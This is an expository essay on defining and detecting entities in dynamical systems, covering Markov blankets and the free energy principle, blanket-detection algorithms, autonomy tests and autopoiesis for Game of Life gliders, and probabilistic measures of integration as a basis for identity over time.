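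The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the Markov blanket as an aid to inference in networks of variables. A variable's blanket consists of the variables that directly influence it (its parents), the variables it directly influences (its children), and its children's other parents.

Friston (2013), in *Life as we know it*, based a theory of life on Markov blankets. He argues that if things interact only at short range, distant things should be independent given what lies between them, so blankets should exist. He divides the blanket into sensory variables, which carry influence inwards, and active variables, which carry it outwards. He then argues that in any ergodic random system with a blanket (roughly, one that settles into stable long-run statistics), the inside will appear to infer the state of the outside and to act to preserve itself. Friston calls his proof heuristic, but concludes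 that life is "an inevitable and emergent property" of such systems. This argument became the free energy principle.

Later versions make broader claims. In *The Markov blankets of life* (2018), Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues argue that every living system has a Markov blanket and that blankets nest inside larger ones. *How do inner screens enable imaginative experience?* applies the principle to anything that physically exists and can be told apart from its environment.

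### Finding a blanket among 128 particles

Friston illustrated his argument with a simulated soup of 128 particles moving in two dimensions. Each particle also has some inner variables. Particles influence each other only when they are less than one unit of distance apart. Biehl sets out how the method finds a blanket in this soup:

1. For a given time $t$, make a table $A$ with a row and a column for every particle. Enter 1 for each pair that came within range of each other during the preceding 256 seconds, and 0 for each pair that did not.
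2. Calculate $B = A + A^T + A^T A$, where $A^T$ is the same table with rows and columns exchanged. The first two terms link parents and children, and the last links particles that have a child in common.
3. Find the principal eigenvector of $B$. This gives each particle a score, which is high if the particle has strong links to other particles with high scores.
4. Take the eight particles with the highest scores as the inside.
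5. Use $A$ again to find the particles that influence these eight, which are sensory, and the particles that the eight influence, which are active. Everything else is external.

The calculation is redone at each time, so the inside can consist of different particles at different times. The resulting entities have many parts and can exchange them. They also vary between histories, but Biehl points out that the method always picks eight particles, so there is exactly one entity at every moment of every history. The method would find one even in a thin gas where nothing had clumped together, and it could never find two. Biehl also notes that the number eight is arbitrary, and that nothing in the method explains why the inside at one moment is the same thing as the inside at the next.

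The mathematical argument in Friston's paper is more restrictive than the simulation. It divides the system's coordinates into external, sensory, active and internal ones. This division never changes, so this blanket is a fixed set of variables, and it fails the criteria on movement and on variation between histories for the same reasons the perception-action loop does.

### What kind of fact is a blanket?

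Even for fixed variables, researchers disagreed about what a blanket is. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found two different definitions in the literature. Friston's 2013 paper defines the blanket by which variables influence which:

$$\dot\psi = f_\psi(\psi,s,a), \quad \dot s = f_s(\psi,s,a), \quad \dot a = f_a(s,a,\lambda), \quad \dot\lambda = f_\lambda(s,a,\lambda),$$

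with random noise added to each. Here $s$ stands for the sensory variables and $a$ for the active ones, and no influence passes directly between $\psi$ and $\lambda$. Later papers define the blanket by the system's long-run statistics $p^*$, and require that $\psi$ and $\lambda$ are independent given $s$ and $a$:

$$p^*(\psi,\lambda \mid s,a) = p^*(\psi \mid s,a)\; p^*(\lambda \mid s,a).$$

Biehl and colleagues proved by counterexample that neither the condition on influences nor the condition on statistics implies the other. Friston had claimed in a 2019 monograph that the first guarantees the second.

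They used systems of linear equations, but coin tosses can show why a blanket in the sense of influence need not be a statistical blanket, or the reverse. Suppose the blanket is a new coin toss at every step, and the inside and outside both copy the previous toss. The inside and outside never influence each other, so the blanket separates them in the sense of influence. But they are always equal, and the present toss can't explain this because it is independent of the previous one, so the blanket doesn't separate them statistically. Now suppose the inside is a new toss at every step and the outside copies the inside's previous value. The two are independent at any one moment, even though the inside influences the outside directly.

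Some later papers also assume that there are no circulating flows of certain kinds between the groups of variables. Biehl and colleagues show that this assumption, together with the condition on influences, removes the direct effect of the sensory variables on the inside and of the active variables on the outside. The groups then form a chain in which the outside interacts directly only with the sensory variables, and the inside only with the active ones. The name "sensory" is hard to justify for variables that have no direct effect on the inside, which is supposed to do the sensing.

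They also attack the step from having a blanket to appearing to infer. Friston's argument needs a probability distribution $q(\psi \mid \lambda)$, which the inside variables determine and which one can read as a belief about the outside. The free energy is then

$$F = -\ln p^*(s,a,\lambda) + D\big[q(\psi \mid \lambda)\,\|\,p^*(\psi \mid s,a,\lambda)\big],$$

where $D$ measures how far the belief is from the correct distribution and is zero only when they are equal. Friston's lemma asserts that there is always some $q$ for which the inside and active variables move as the slope of $F$ prescribes. Biehl and colleagues give a system that meets both blanket conditions and has no such $q$. If $q$ may depend on the blanket as well as the inside, the lemma becomes true, but only because one can then set $q$ equal to the correct distribution by definition. They add that their results do not refute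 the general idea, and do not affect models that assume from the outset that an agent minimises free energy.

Friston, Da Costa and Parr responded in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020), and the theory's treatment of blankets has since changed. Beck and Ramstead, writing within the free energy literature, agree in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) that a blanket in the pattern of influences does not generally produce one in the long-run statistics. They instead define blankets over whole paths, requiring the histories of the inside and the outside to be independent once we know the boundary's full history. This works for the coin tosses because the record of past tosses explains why the inside and the outside are equal.

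The repair can fail as Beck and Ramstead state it, though. They say independence follows from the absence of direct interaction between inside and outside, but they allow a boundary variable to depend on both. Suppose the inside and the outside are separate coin tosses, and the boundary then records whether they matched. If we know the boundary's history, we can work out every outside toss from the inside ones, so the two are completely dependent. Friston's original division avoids this problem because each sensory variable responds to the outside and each active variable to the inside, never to both.

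### Too few blankets or too many?

Another objection is that the free energy principle applies to very few systems. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues examined it in linear systems in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021). Beck and Ramstead count them among the researchers who found the principle's near-universal claims hard to reconcile with the conditions it assumes. According to Beck and Ramstead, the debate led to an explicit admission that the steady-state version applies only to a "particular" class of objects, which interact sparsely or weakly with their environment. In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima* (2022), Ramstead and Sakthivadivel accept that Aguilera and colleagues found an ambiguity in the equations for a system's most probable state, but argue that the critique misinterprets free energy and its minima, a separate issue from how common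 blankets are.

In *On Bayesian mechanics*, Ramstead and colleagues conclude that "essentially all physical systems feature Markov blankets". They appeal to the sparse coupling conjecture, which holds that every sufficiently large random system has a blanket if most of its variables do not interact directly. They report proofs, for a broad class of systems, of an approximate form in which the probability of finding a blanket tends to one as the number of variables grows.

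If this is true, it answers the complaint that blankets are rare, but it makes them less useful for finding entities. A litre of seawater is a large system with short-range interactions, and it would have blankets throughout, whether or not it contained a fish. The Game of Life has the same problem. On a large grid, any cell at a given time has nine parent slots one step earlier and nine child slots one step later, and the children's other parents are 24 slots at the same time as the cell. These 42 slots form a blanket around the cell whether a glider is passing or the whole grid is dead, because the blanket depends only on which cells the rule connects.

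Bruineberg and colleagues raised a similar objection in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), where they accuse the free energy literature of treating a modelling tool as if it were a physical boundary. As Beck and Ramstead summarise the criticism, identifying a blanket depends on substantial choices by the modeller, and many interesting systems will appear to have many blankets. Beck and Ramstead largely accept this. They write that a blanket indicates a possible way of dividing a system in two "and nothing else", and that calling something an object has no special metaphysical significance. They consider a label good if it helps us predict and compress what we observe.

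### Letting the blanket move

Other critics had pointed out that flames and organisms keep exchanging their matter, so no fixed set of variables could be their boundary. Many papers on the free energy principle had required a blanket to consist of the same elements throughout. Beck and Ramstead think this requirement wrongly excludes a flame moving along a fuse and wrongly admits any arbitrary segment of the fuse. They drop it, which makes the number of possible blankets much larger still, and choose the division into objects that allows the simplest accurate model of the whole system.

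Their algorithm works on recordings of many small elements, such as the temperature at each point of a fuse. It gives each element, at each time, one of three labels: inside, boundary or environment. It also summarises what each group is doing with a few hidden variables. In the version that they tested with a single object, these follow a linear rule,

$$\begin{pmatrix}\psi'\\ b'\\ \lambda'\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}A_{\psi\psi} & A_{\psi b} & 0\\ A_{b\psi} & A_{bb} & A_{b\lambda}\\ 0 & A_{\lambda b} & A_{\lambda\lambda}\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\psi\\ b\\ \lambda\end{pmatrix} + \text{constant} + \text{noise}.$$

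The two zeros prevent the inside and the environment from influencing each other directly. An element's label may change over time, but it can't go from "inside" to "environment" without passing through "boundary".

Neither the labels nor the hidden variables are known at the start, so the algorithm alternates between them. It estimates the labels from its current guess about the hidden variables, then the hidden variables from the labels, and then adjusts the numbers in the matrix and the other parameters. Beck and Ramstead repeated this for 50 rounds of training. They ran the procedure at least ten times for each system and kept the run with the best score. A closer fit to the data improves the score, and needless complexity lowers it.

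| System | What it consists of | What the algorithm labelled as objects |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's cradle | Five hanging balls that pass on momentum when they collide | The moving balls, on whichever side they are |
| Burning fuse | Fuel, oxidiser and temperature at 200 points | The burning zone |
| Lorenz attractor | One point moving chaotically between two loops | The point while it is near the left-hand loop |
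| Particle Lenia | Particles that gather into a cell-like cluster | Five objects, including a membrane and a nucleus |

The fuse is the most convincing case. Beck and Ramstead trained the algorithm on 200 simulated flames, which burned at different speeds and sometimes went out. The algorithm labelled the burning zone as the inside, its front and back edges as the boundary, and both the burned and the unburned fuse as environment. In one simulation the flame went out at about time 120, and after that no part of the fuse was labelled as inside. Some training runs produced less sensible divisions, such as one that treated the burned part of the fuse as the object, but these had lower scores.

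In Newton's cradle, an older method that looks for a fixed blanket in the forces always found one object around the middle ball, however many balls were swinging. The new algorithm most often labelled the swinging balls as the object, the still balls as the environment, and any balls in the middle of a collision as the boundary. Most of the time, no ball was labelled as the boundary. Another common solution labelled the still balls as the boundary, the moving balls on one side as the object, and those on the other side as the environment. Beck and Ramstead note that people also tend to see the cradle in one of these two ways.

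The fuse satisfies all three criteria. The flame has parts in space and time, it occupies different points of the fuse as it moves, and in different histories it can be somewhere else or absent. The last point is an advance on Friston's soup, which always contained exactly one entity, and it means that the object is no longer a fixed set of variables. All the slots labelled "inside" in one history, together with their observed values, form a spatiotemporal pattern.

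There are still fixed variables at a higher level. The hidden variable that summarises the inside exists at every time step, even when no ball or point on the fuse has the corresponding label. The object can appear and disappear because its presence depends on the labels. If we identified it with the hidden variable instead, it would exist in every history, like the agent in the perception-action loop.

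The results for the other two systems are less reassuring. The Lorenz attractor example has only one moving point, which the algorithm labels as an object on the left and as environment on the right. Beck and Ramstead suggest that this amounts to detecting a change of phase, which is reasonable, but it means that an "object" in their sense need not be a thing. In Particle Lenia, the five objects were a disordered cloud, a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a loose nucleus and a tight nucleus. When the membrane grew rotating, tail-like structures, the algorithm gave it a new object label, although most people would say that one membrane had changed its shape. Eight particles between the nucleus and the membrane also kept switching from one object to another. The algorithm can therefore label every particle at every moment without determining which labels belong to the same thing over time.

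Beck and Ramstead had to choose in advance how many objects the model could contain (eleven for Particle Lenia) and how many hidden variables each could have. They say this version is unreliable for prediction. Its linear rule treats every non-linear effect as noise, and its labels change regardless of what the boundary is doing, so without new data they soon become uninformative. This is a problem for a method that justifies its labels by their predictive value. Beck and Ramstead claim to have settled the debate over moving blankets empirically. Their simulations do show that a blanket can follow a flame, but four small examples can't show that the simplest model will generally divide a system into the things that are really there.

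### Testing a boundary by interfering with it

Statistical boundaries depend on a probability distribution over states or histories. Doubrovinski proposes a boundary for cellular automata that needs only one history and the ability to alter it. He changes the contents of a group of cells, which he calls a window, in every possible way, leaving the rest of the grid as it was. He then does the same with the window's collar, the ring of cells just outside it. The window is autonomous at a later time if one can recover almost everything about the changes to the window, and almost nothing about the changes to the collar, from some connected region that is easy to locate. This later region may lie in different cells from the original window, and under most rules the result can depend on what else is on the grid. So this kind of boundary can in principle move and differ between histories.

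Doubrovinski tried it on the parity rule, under which a cell is live at the next step exactly when an odd number of its four nearest neighbours are live now. This rule copies every pattern. When the number of steps is a large enough power of two, there are four exact copies of the starting pattern, moving outwards in four directions. He took a square of 16 cells and followed the copy that moves east. Changes to a collar one cell wide left no trace in that region at steps 8, 16, 24 and 32, but they left 12 bits at steps 5, 7, 9, 15 and 17. He also proved that these numbers are the same for every window of the same shape, regardless of its position or contents. A square of empty space is therefore as autonomous as one containing a pattern. Doubrovinski concludes that the parity rule has no preferred individuals, which seems right for a rule that treats all patterns alike.

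A rule would have to produce real boundaries to single out some windows, and Doubrovinski explains why two simple ways of adding them fail. If a membrane is just a particular state of some cells, the test itself destroys it, because randomly changing those cells almost always makes a hole. If the membrane consists of special cells that the rule never allows to change, it survives, but the enclosed regions are already visible in the rule, so there is nothing left to discover. He concludes that the membrane has to be a state that the system repairs after damage.

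## What makes an entity the same thing from one moment to the next?

A boundary separates a thing from its surroundings, but we also need to know which thing at the next moment is the same one. Biehl calls this the problem of identity, which he defines broadly as choosing one entity set from all the patterns in a system. The choice settles questions about space, such as whether a leg belongs with the rest of an animal, and questions about time, such as whether the glider we see now is the one we saw ten steps ago.

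The trivial answer, that every pattern is an entity, doesn't help with either kind of question, because under it a glider followed from step to step is an entity, and so is a glider at one step together with a distant block at the next. People who believe in unrestricted composition face the same problem, since they still need a way to distinguish a leg and its own body from a leg and part of a nearby tree trunk. Biehl suggests looking for a relation that holds between the parts of an animal and holds less, or not at all, between a leg and a tree trunk. In a Markov chain this relation has to come from the dynamics, because nothing else connects one part of the system to another.

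### Scoring each moment separately

One approach is to use the dynamics to score every cell at every time step, and then look for cells that stand out. Shalizi, Haslinger and colleagues (2005) developed two such scores, or filters, in *Automatic Filters for the Detection of Coherent Structure in Spatiotemporal Systems*. Neither needs a description of the structures beforehand.

Their first filter, local sensitivity, measures how much difference a small change makes. They replaced a cell and its near neighbours with every possible combination of values and ran the automaton forward a fixed number of steps each time. The score is the average share of cells that turned out differently, among those the change could have reached.

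Their second filter, local statistical complexity, requires only observation. A cell's past light cone consists of the earlier cells that could have influenced it, and its future light cone consists of the later cells that it could influence. Shalizi and colleagues grouped together all past cones that give the same probabilities for the future cone. If $s$ is the group that a cell's past belongs to, the cell's score is

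$$C = -\log_2 \Pr(s).$$

A cell scores 1 bit if its group occurs half the time and 10 bits if its group occurs once in 1,024 times, so cells in rarer groups score higher.

They tried both filters on one-dimensional automata in which each cell depends on itself and its two neighbours. Under rules 54 and 110, small structures travel through a regular background, much as gliders cross an empty grid, and both filters made these structures stand out. Linear rules, such as the parity rule that Doubrovinski studied, give every cell the same sensitivity, which agrees with his conclusion that the parity rule has no preferred individuals.

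But the two filters can pick out different structures. In an automaton that forms rotating spirals, the walls between spirals scored lowest on sensitivity, because the spirals quickly erase any change there, and highest on complexity, because predicting a wall takes a lot of information.

Neither filter connects a structure at one moment to the same structure at the next. A travelling structure leaves a dark track in the filtered picture, but the person looking at the picture decides that the track belongs to one thing. Biehl raises this objection against Shalizi and colleagues and against later filters by Lizier and colleagues (2008) and Flecker and colleagues (2011), though he adds that none of them set out to define entities. The gap hardly matters for a glider on its own, since there is only one track to follow, but it does matter when gliders collide.

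### Two gliders in, one glider out

In the following collision, O is a live cell and a dot is a dead one:

```
Step 0        Step 2        Step 3
.....O....    ..........    ..........
......OO..    .....O.O..    ..O....O..
.OO..OO...    .OOO..OO..    ..OOOO.O..
O.O.......    ...O..O...    .O.O..OO..
..O.......    ..O.......    ..........

Step 7        Step 8        Step 10
..........    ..........    ..........
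...O......    ...O......    ...O......
...OOO..O.    ...O.O....    ..O.......
....O...O.    ...OO...OO    ..OOO.....
......O.O.    .......O..    ..........
```

The left-hand glider is moving up and to the right, and the right-hand one down and to the right. Both are intact at step 2. At step 3 an eleventh live cell appears between them, and from then until step 7 the grid contains no separate glider, only a changing jumble of live cells. At step 8 five of the live cells form a glider again. The other three have died out by step 10, and the glider moves down and to the left.

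When two gliders collide in Conway's Game of Life and one glider emerges, the left-hand glider may have bounced, since the emerging glider travels in exactly the opposite direction. Alternatively, the right-hand glider may have turned a corner, or both gliders may have ended and a third begun. Conway's rule fixes the value of every cell throughout but gives no basis for choosing among these descriptions.

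Using a filter wouldn't let us decide between them either. Shalizi and colleagues did not test theirs on the Game of Life, but under rule 54 most collisions had the highest complexity of anything in the picture. A similar result here would show two tracks running into a dark patch and one coming out. We could set a threshold and count all connected cells above it as one entity, but Biehl points out that this would often merge all the highlighted structures. Here, both original gliders, the jumble and the final glider would become a single entity, shaped like a Y in space and time.

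### The same organisation

Another approach bases identity on how a thing maintains itself. In the 1970s the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described a living system as a network of processes that produces the components those processes depend on. They called this autopoiesis, or self-creation. *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016) illustrates the idea with three chemical reactions that make one another possible. A fourth reaction uses a product of the third but contributes nothing to the other three, so it isn't part of the closed set. In an organism, the molecules come and go while this closed organisation stays the same. *A heterogenetic theory of living systems* (2026) notes that several theories of life share this structure and express closure as a fixed point, meaning that the network's activity produces the same network again.

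Autopoiesis also requires a boundary. *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life* (2020) quotes the two conditions Randall Beer uses. Under the closure condition, the network of processes must produce components whose interactions maintain those same processes. Under the boundary condition, the network must produce and maintain its own spatial boundary, and the boundary must help make the processes possible.

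Beer first examined a glider in these terms in 2004 and ten years later published a fuller account, which Biehl describes. The components are the values of cells. The processes, which Beer sorts into five classes, are the updates that determine a cell's next value from its neighbourhood. Each value results from one process and contributes to others at the next step, so the components and processes form a network. The network is closed if the same relations between them occur again later. Beer derives the boundary from what this recurrence requires of the surrounding cells.

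Beer studied the block, the glider and the blinker, which is a line of three live cells that keeps switching between horizontal and vertical. Conway's rule lets us follow the live cells of each:

| Structure | What happens at each step | When the arrangement returns |
|---|---|---|
| Block | All four live cells survive | After one step, in the same cells |
| Blinker | The middle cell survives, the two ends die, and two cells beside the middle come alive | After two steps, in the same cells |
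| Glider | Three live cells survive, two die and two come alive | After four steps, one cell further along the diagonal |

The boundary consists of dead cells. Twelve of them surround the block, and if any one were live, at least one of the block's cells would have a fourth live neighbour and die. The glider has 17 dead boundary cells and five live cells, and Beer counts all 22 as the glider.

Beer concluded that all three structures satisfy both conditions. The case is stronger for the blinker and the glider than for the block. At each step, two live cells of a blinker or glider die and join the layer of dead cells around it, so the structure makes part of its own boundary. The dead cells around a block would be dead in an empty grid too, so it is doubtful that the block produces them. *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life* assumes, as a working hypothesis, that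 Beer's result extends to every pattern that stays still, oscillates or travels in the Game of Life.

Organisation explains how a glider can leave all its original cells and still be a glider, but it doesn't explain which glider it is, since two gliders at opposite ends of a grid have the same organisation. Philosophers call exact resemblance *qualitative* identity, and being one thing rather than two *numerical* identity (*Identity Over Time*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2005, 2026 revision by Gallois and Kurtsal). Closure gives us something close to qualitative identity, but following one glider through time requires numerical identity.

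Beer (2020), in *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis*, counts a glider at one step as the same glider at the next if the later one lies entirely within the region the earlier one can influence (its light cone).

Beer needed the rule to count how many gliders begin, persist and end on a random grid. If each cell is live with probability $p$, the chance of finding a glider at a given place is

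$$16\,p^5(1-p)^{17},$$

because a glider has 16 possible configurations, each with five live and seventeen dead cells. The chance is highest at $p = 5/22$, where we would expect about 1.2 gliders on a grid of 100 by 100 cells. Beer found that their surroundings destroy almost all of these gliders in the first step, and that nearly all the gliders present after that step are new. Counting gliders at each step without a rule for identity would have missed this turnover.

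In the collision above, no glider exists at step 3, so under Beer's rule both earlier gliders end and the one at step 8 is new.

### When closure lapses

This verdict seems reasonable here, but the strict rule behind it can give awkward results. Biehl reports that Beer recognised a difficulty with the rule, under which a structure loses its identity if a disturbance interrupts its closure, even if the structure then recovers. We wouldn't say that an animal had lost its identity because its heart stopped for a minute and started again.

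Beer considers two looser rules. Under one, a structure keeps its identity as long as it has the potential for closure. He doubts this rule because a series of disturbances could take a structure further and further from its original organisation, until it is hard to say what its organisation is supposed to be.

The collision poses another problem because the jumble at steps 3 to 7, which has the potential to become a glider, came from both earlier gliders. If the final glider were the same as both of them, they would be the same as each other, because identity is symmetrical and transitive. But they were two separate gliders at step 0. Extending Beer's light-cone rule from one step to six leads to the same contradiction, since the glider at step 8 lies within the region that each glider at step 2 could influence.

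Beer's other suggestion is that any closure is enough, not just the original one. A blinker could then turn into a glider and remain the same individual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes substance concepts, which apply to a thing for as long as it exists, from phase concepts such as "child", which can stop applying to a thing without that thing ceasing to exist. The strict rule treats "glider" as a substance concept, while the looser rule treats it as a phase of something more general. Both rules are coherent, and the automaton's update rule doesn't determine which to choose.

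Biehl thinks any of these options could lead to an automatic method that searches all spatiotemporal patterns for closures, reconstructs their boundaries and collects the results into an entity set. Beer has not given a general definition of this kind, and Biehl thinks this is probably because the edge cases are undecided.

Later work has extended the theory without settling these questions. *Bittorio revisited* (Beer, 2019) derives all possible lives of a glider in sufficiently small grids. Gaul's thesis, *Biological Organisation and Viability*, extends Beer's theory to a broader class of automata and to a version in continuous space. Gaul thinks autopoiesis should be able to answer the question of when a cell dies.

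### The whole history at once

With all of these rules, we start with a thing at one moment and try to find it at the next. Biehl instead evaluates whole spatiotemporal patterns, so there is no need to match up separate moments afterwards. This resembles the philosophical position called four-dimensionalism or perdurantism, which holds that a thing extends through time as it does through space and has different parts at different times. On the opposing view, endurantism, a thing has only spatial parts and is wholly present at every moment of its existence.

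The two views explain differently how one metal plate can be round on Monday and square on Tuesday, even though nothing can be both round and square. One answer is that the plate stands in the relation "round at" to Monday and "square at" to Tuesday. The philosopher David Lewis, a four-dimensionalist, objects that being round is not a relation to anything. A four-dimensionalist can say instead that the plate has a round part on Monday and a square part on Tuesday, just as a road can be narrow in one village and wide in the next.

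Patterns avoid the contradiction in a similar way. Cell 2 can be black at time 1 and white at time 2 because $X_{2,1}$ and $X_{2,2}$ are different slots. This makes patterns look four-dimensional, and Biehl describes them that way. But the formalism doesn't settle the philosophical dispute, because an endurantist could accept every calculation and read each pattern as the record of one thing that is wholly present at each moment.

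The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Persistence in Time* also lists the stage view, which holds that the things we ordinarily talk about are momentary stages, suitably related to earlier and later ones. The filters of Shalizi and colleagues come close to providing such stages, but they don't provide the relation that connects them.

Four-dimensionalism doesn't provide the relation by itself either. In the collision, one pattern covers the left-hand glider up to step 2, and another also includes the final glider. The same is true of the right-hand glider. All of these patterns occur in the history, so we still have to choose which ones are entities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis's answer depends on whether the momentary parts are suitably related to form one extended thing. Biehl's test, complete local integration, checks whether the parts of a pattern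 make one another more probable. It doesn't require any organisation to return, so the later parts of an entity need not resemble the earlier ones.

### Can two entities overlap?

One way to narrow the choice is to forbid entities to overlap. Consider a cup that loses its handle. Before the accident, the cup is larger than the "truncated cup", which is everything except the handle. Afterwards both consist of the same atoms. They can't have become identical, because the cup once had a handle and the truncated cup never did. Lewis treats them as two four-dimensional objects that share their later part. Some endurantists also accept two objects, and say that they now occupy the same place. Both views have the drawback of allowing two things to be in one place at one time.

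Biehl states the opposite, common-sense principle as *general non-interpenetration*. Suppose $y_B$ and $z_C$ are any two different entities in the set, where $B$ and $C$ are the slots they occupy. Then

$$\Pr(y_B \text{ and } z_C \text{ both occur}) = 0 \quad \text{whenever } B \cap C \neq \emptyset.$$

If they share a slot, they can never occur in the same history. This principle would allow at most one of the two original gliders to include the final one, but it would not determine which. It would also allow the final glider to be new.

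It would have trouble even before the collision. The two gliders' live cells are separate at steps 1 and 2, but their layers of dead cells share two cells. If a glider consists of 22 cells, as Beer says, then these two gliders overlap and can't both be entities. We could leave out the dead cells, but then gliders would lose the boundary that Beer's account requires.

A weaker form applies only to entities with identical pasts. Write $y_{\leq t}$ for the part of an entity $y$ up to time $t$, and $y_{>t}$ for the rest. If two entities $y$ and $z$ have the same past, $y_{\leq t} = z_{\leq t}$, but different futures, $y_{>t} \neq z_{>t}$, the condition is

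$$\Pr\big(y_{>t} \text{ and } z_{>t} \text{ both occur} \mid y_{\leq t}\big) = 0.$$

Two entities that have been the same up to now can differ later only in different histories. In Biehl's example of a violation, two light beams make a single spot on a wall and then drift apart.

The formula should apply only to non-empty pasts. Before two gliders have formed, both have empty pasts, which are trivially identical, so the condition read literally would forbid any two gliders that form after the first time step from occurring in the same history. This restriction fits Biehl's use of the condition, which covers only entities that already exist at time $t$.

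Whether cell division satisfies these conditions depends on how we count the cells:

| Entities in the set | General form | Past-specific form |
|---|---|---|
| The mother cell, which ends, and two daughters, which begin | satisfied | satisfied |
| One entity that continues as two separate pieces | satisfied | satisfied |
| Two entities, each made up of the mother's life and one daughter's | violated | violated |
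| The whole lineage and also each daughter | violated | satisfied |

Biehl takes the second option, so he sees no conflict between cell division and non-interpenetration. The first option, which is closer to how biologists count cells, also avoids the conflict.

Cells inside an organism are a harder case. A liver cell and the animal it belongs to share all of the cell's slots, so they can't both be entities under the general form. Biehl acknowledges this and suggests that either there may be levels of organisation, with no overlap between the cells at one level, or the cells may not be entities. The second suggestion would be hard to accept, since he counts bacteria as agents and a liver cell is at least as complex.

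The past-specific form allows the liver cell, because the animal existed before the cell did and their pasts differ. But it has trouble with the animal's first cell. Most animals begin as a single fertilised egg. If the egg and the animal are both entities and both begin at fertilisation, they occupy the same slots with the same values until the first division. After that, within the same history, the animal continues as two cells and the egg does not. To satisfy even this weaker condition, we would have to say that the egg was never a separate entity from the animal, or that the animal began later than the egg.

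Biehl treats non-interpenetration as a possible axiom and does not claim to have established it. He values the past-specific form mainly because it makes his definition of perception unique. The entities identified by complete local integration do not always satisfy it.

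## Can a probability measure pick out the entities?

Half a soap bubble lasts for a split second, while a whole one can last for minutes, so anyone who finds one half can be almost certain that the other half is there too. Similarly, an arm rarely exists without a body attached, but its presence makes a nearby rock barely more probable. The relation also holds over time. If there is an animal here now, it is more likely that there was one nearby a moment ago and that there will be one nearby a moment from now.

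Biehl proposes using this relation to choose the entities from all the patterns in a Markov chain. The idea is that every part of an entity makes every other part more probable. Biehl, Ikegami and Polani (2017) worked out the mathematics in *Specific and Complete Local Integration of Patterns in Bayesian Networks* and tried it on two very small systems.

### From the idea to a formula

Take a pattern $x_A$ and choose some of its slots, $b$. The part $x_b$ makes the rest of the pattern more probable if

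$$\frac{p(x_{A\setminus b} \mid x_b)}{p(x_{A\setminus b})} > 1, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p(x_A) > p(x_b)\,p(x_{A\setminus b}).$$

The product on the right is the probability that the pattern would have if its two parts were independent.

Biehl requires a pattern to pass the test for every possible division, into any number of parts, because a pattern can pass for every division into two parts and still fail for a division into three. Suppose that three cells are each black half the time, that any two of them are both black 22% of the time, and that all three are black 12% of the time. Three black cells then pass every two-way test, because 0.12 is more than $0.5 \times 0.22 = 0.11$. But they fail the three-way test, because independent cells would all be black 12.5% of the time.

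Write $\pi$ for a division of the pattern and $b$ for each of its parts. The *specific local integration* of the pattern for that division is

$$\mathrm{mi}_\pi(x_A) = \log_2 \frac{p(x_A)}{\prod_{b\in\pi} p(x_b)}.$$

A score of 1 bit means that the pattern is twice as probable as it would be if the parts were independent. A score of 0 means that it is exactly as probable. *Complete local integration*, written ι, is the lowest score over all divisions into two or more parts:

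$$\iota(x_A) = \min_{\pi} \mathrm{mi}_\pi(x_A).$$

A pattern with $\iota > 0$ is an ι-entity. The score is at most $-\log_2 p(x_A)$, and a pattern reaches this limit if none of its parts ever occurs without the rest. The score is negative when partial matches are common, for example when the pattern usually appears with one part missing.

The formula differs slightly from the idea behind it. In an ι-entity, each part makes the rest, taken together, more probable, but it need not make any other single part more probable. Suppose that two cells are independent coin tosses and a third is black exactly when their colours differ. The pattern "black, white, black" has probability 1/4, and for every division into parts, the parts' probabilities multiply to 1/8, so ι is 1 bit. Yet learning the colour of any one cell doesn't change the probabilities for any other single cell.

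Unlike the three criteria for entity sets, this measure depends on the dynamics. On a grid where every cell is an independent coin toss at every step, all scores are 0, so no pattern with more than one slot is an entity. Biehl and colleagues treat single slots inconsistently. They count them as entities in this example but exclude them in the proof of their main theorem, on the grounds that a single slot cannot be divided.

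### Two cells that never change

Their simplest example with any structure has two cells and three time steps. Each cell keeps its starting colour, the cells don't influence each other, and the four possible starting rows are equally likely.

The pattern in which cell 1 is white (0) at all three times has probability 1/2, because the cell starts white half the time and then stays white. Every part of the pattern also has probability 1/2. If the pattern is cut into two parts, the product of their probabilities is 1/4 and the score is 1 bit. With three parts, the product is 1/8 and the score is 2 bits. The minimum is 1 bit, so the pattern is an entity.

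The histories of both cells together have probability 1/4. Separating cell 1 from cell 2 also gives $1/2 \times 1/2 = 1/4$, so the score for this division is 0 and the pair is not an entity. This is the right result because the two cells are unrelated.

The example also shows why Biehl takes the minimum score instead of averaging the scores over all divisions. There are 202 ways to divide the six slots into two or more parts, and the average score for the pair is about 2.6 bits, so an average would hide the one division that matters.

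In each of the four histories, Biehl and colleagues found eight ι-entities with more than one slot, all with an ι of exactly 1 bit. Four belong to each cell: its full history, and its colours at times 0 and 1, at times 1 and 2, and at times 0 and 2. The shorter ones are less plausible as entities. One exists at times 0 and 2 but not at time 1, which is strange because the cell never changed. The measure also gives no reason to prefer the full history, since all four have the same ι.

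The tie occurs because ι depends on a pattern's weakest division. Lengthening a history adds places to divide it and cannot strengthen the existing weak places. So a pattern does not get a higher ι for including a thing's whole life.

Biehl and colleagues suggest that entities inside larger entities might eventually help explain multicellular organisms, though they warn that the example is far too simple to support this. The comparison is also doubtful because the smaller entities here are stretches of a single cell's history, which are more like a dog between Monday and Wednesday than like one of the dog's liver cells. They also violate even the weaker form of non-interpenetration, because a cell's full history and its history up to time 1 have the same past and occur together.

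### Dividing a complete history

Instead of testing one pattern at a time, we can start with a complete history and look for good ways to divide it. The six slots have 203 divisions if we include leaving the history whole. Biehl calculated the score of each:

| Score in bits | Number of divisions | Number that remain | Example of one that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | Each cell's full history |
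| 1 | 18 | 6 | One full history, and the other cut in two |
| 2 | 71 | 11 | Both histories cut in two |
| 3 | 78 | 6 | One history cut in two, the other in three |
| 4 | 34 | 1 | Six single slots |

For the third column, we discard any division that can be cut more finely without raising its score. For example, we discard the undivided history because it scores 0 and so does the division into two cells. The 25 divisions that remain are exactly the ones that never put slots from both cells in the same part.

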